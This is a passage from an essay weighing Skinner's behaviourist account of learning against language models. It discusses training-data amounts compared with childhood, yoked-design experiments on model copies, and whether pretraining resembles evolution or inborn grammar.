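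That is a sound standard, and some internal states of networks meet it. Yang and Park's networks learned a new task much better once they had the true coordinates of the cities, and removing one direction from a teacher's internal activity nearly eliminated subliminal learning. These states are more like electrons than resistance, because experimenters can change them and see the effect on behavior. They don't prove understanding, but they show that "we know the mechanism" is true only of the procedure that sets the weights, since researchers had to discover what the weights had come to do.

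Roitblat also maintains that a model must learn each link between a context and a token separately. The evidence is against this, because the Pythia models made sensible predictions for passages that occur only once in their training text. Roitblat's best example, an older one, is ChatGPT's answer that a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead weigh the same. A web search found 4,750 results for a familiar version of the riddle, with a pound of each, and only one for Roitblat's version, posted after the model's training. ChatGPT had evidently given the answer it learned from the common version.

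A reader of the later essay asked Gemini Flash whether "Blood Moon" would still be a good name for the moon during an eclipse if blood were blue and the air scattered long wavelengths of light most instead of short ones. The name would still fit, because the light reaching the moon would also be blue, and Gemini got this right. This is only one anecdote, but the question is very unlikely to have been common in training text.

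### What experimenters can do with a network and not with a child

Skinner accepted that the history behind a person's behavior is often lost. The recordings of Nina, the child whose parents' questions Legate and Yang counted, contain 46,499 sentences, less than 2% of the estimated 2.5 million utterances a child hears by age three. Researchers can search all the text used to train Pythia and Olmo, so **Skinner's program of explaining behavior by its history suits these networks better than it suited people.** It suits commercial models less well, since most companies don't release their training text.

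With a network, unlike a child, experimenters can also repeat the training with one thing changed, as Tice and colleagues did when they added documents about well-behaved AI. They can change its built-in structure too, for instance by training it on nested brackets before it sees any English.

Even a standard animal experiment becomes cleaner with language models. In the 1960s Seligman and others gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shocks for both by its own action. The partners later made poor attempts to escape shocks they could have avoided, and the experimenters concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. This arrangement, called a yoked design, has two weaknesses. Each shock ends when the dog in control acts, so the timing suits that dog better than its partner, and no two dogs are alike to begin with.

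*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies the design to two copies of one language model. Both copies get the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. The copies start with identical weights, which rules out individual differences, and the experimenters choose the answers, so the rewards should not suit one copy's habits better than the other's. Having control over the rewards in the first round of training changed how fast a copy learned in the next. One would expect some difference, because training on different answers produces different weights. Still, this question from animal learning has a clearer answer in a network than it had in animals.

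### Thirty thousand years of childhood

The comparison is weakest on the amount of experience. King puts a child's input at 10 million tokens a year and a language model's at around 300 billion. The table converts several figures into years of childhood at King's rate for a child, ignoring the small difference between words and tokens.

| Learner | Amount of language | Years of childhood |
|---|---|---|
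| Child at age five | 50 million | 5 |
| Language model, King's figure | 300 billion | 30,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 590,000 |
| Language model, Pinker's figure | 10 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, say the central mystery of language learning is how children succeed with so little input. Gardner's answer was that adults tailor what children hear. Pinker doubts that this is enough, since many cultures don't use most features of this simplified speech and many children learn from their peers. He adds that a model trained on as much of it as a child hears would not be close to smart. Results from the grammar benchmark mostly support him, since its Transformers learned very little about questions from a child-sized amount of text.

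King concludes more broadly that language models can't settle the dispute between empiricists such as Skinner and rationalists such as Chomsky. Some philosophers have argued that the models refute empiricism because the models work only with built-in biases. King replies that this misreads empiricists, who accept built-in equipment as long as experiments establish what it is. But the models do not vindicate empiricism about people either, because systems that work differently can perform similarly, just as a digital watch and a mechanical one can both keep good time.

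The other difference King identifies is that children's first words are tied to what they see and feel, while a language model learns words from other words. In Skinner's terms this is a serious gap. A model trained only on text has never seen rain or gone without water, so its "It's raining" can't be a tact and its "Water!" can't be a mand. Both are intraverbals, responses prompted by other words. Models that also take in images come closer to producing tacts, but it is hard to see what would count as thirst in a model.

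Studies of people also provide better evidence about Skinner's account of speech than chatbots can. Chomsky's 1959 complaint that the account rested on research with animals was fair at the time. King cites a count of 369 empirical studies of Skinner's verbal operants between 2004 and 2016, and people are the natural subjects for such studies.

### Where history ends and built-in structure begins

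Gardner remarked that AI needs no preparation of the kind that evolution gave us. This is true of a network with random weights. It is false of the model that a company fine-tunes, which has already read trillions of words. Leaving out the optimizer and the random seed, one can write pretraining and fine-tuning as

$$M_1 = F(D_1, O_1;\ A, w_0), \qquad M_2 = F(D_2, O_2;\ A, M_1)$$

Here $M_1$ is the pretrained model and $M_2$ the fine-tuned one. In Skinner's late formula $b = F(h, e)$, behavior $b$ depends on the individual's history $h$ and on what happened to its ancestors, $e$. The fine-tuning data correspond to $h$ and the pretraining text to $e$. The boundary between $h$ and $e$ shifts again when someone starts to use the model.

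| Episode of learning | History | Built-in structure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the training text | network design and starting weights |
| Fine-tuning | examples and rewards | the pretrained model |
| One conversation | everything written so far | the finished model |

In the rock-paper-scissors game, for example, the history consisted of the 80 rounds and the rule. Claude's flexibility and GPT-5.2's rigidity were built in, though they came from training.

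Much of the disagreement over whether data explain a model comes from people drawing the line between data and built-in structure in different places. For example, researchers can count the base model's influence on cognitive biases in favor of built-in structure or, if the biases came from the pretraining text, in favor of data. A network's design can also depend on data. Teney and colleagues tuned their activation functions on one kind of text before training new models on another.

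The line between what an animal inherits and what it learns is fixed at or near conception, and nobody can rerun the evolution that came before. Garcia's rats are therefore clear evidence against environmental determinism, because no experience in a rat's life is needed to explain why it associates its illness with taste. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent of the rat's ancestry is the pretraining data, which a developer with enough money can edit before training the model again.

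In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that pretraining is literally a form of evolution. They borrow a ranking from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behavior and Skinnerian creatures learn from consequences during their lives. They place language models in pretraining with the Darwinian creatures. Random starting weights supply the variation, each adjustment is a small mutation, and prediction error acts as selection. The amount of training text also fits evolution better than a single lifetime of learning. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words, which would take a person about 2,850 years to read at 200 words a minute without a break. If they are right, the success of language models is not evidence about how children learn, and a pretrained network may contain something like the grammar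 that children are born with.

Pretraining resembles evolution more in its role than in how it works. Mutations occur without regard to their effects, whereas the optimizer calculates which change will reduce the error. Pretraining also changes a single network instead of selecting among a population of them. Calling the process evolution doesn't exclude it from Skinner's account, because he regarded evolution and reinforcement as two kinds of selection by consequences. The suggestion about inborn grammar is more useful because it can be tested. If pretraining gives a network the equivalent of a newborn's innate endowment, the network should learn an unfamiliar human language from about as much speech as a child hears.

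Pretraining text also differs from a natural environment in that people wrote it for other people to understand, whereas the poisons and predators that a rat's ancestors faced were not there to be understood by rats. The writers already had human brains and had already learned to talk, so if people have an inborn grammar, its effects run through the text and the network learns from them. The network's success can therefore show that a learner without an inborn grammar can pick up a grammar from other people's sentences, but not that people would have come to speak in those sentences without an inborn grammar.
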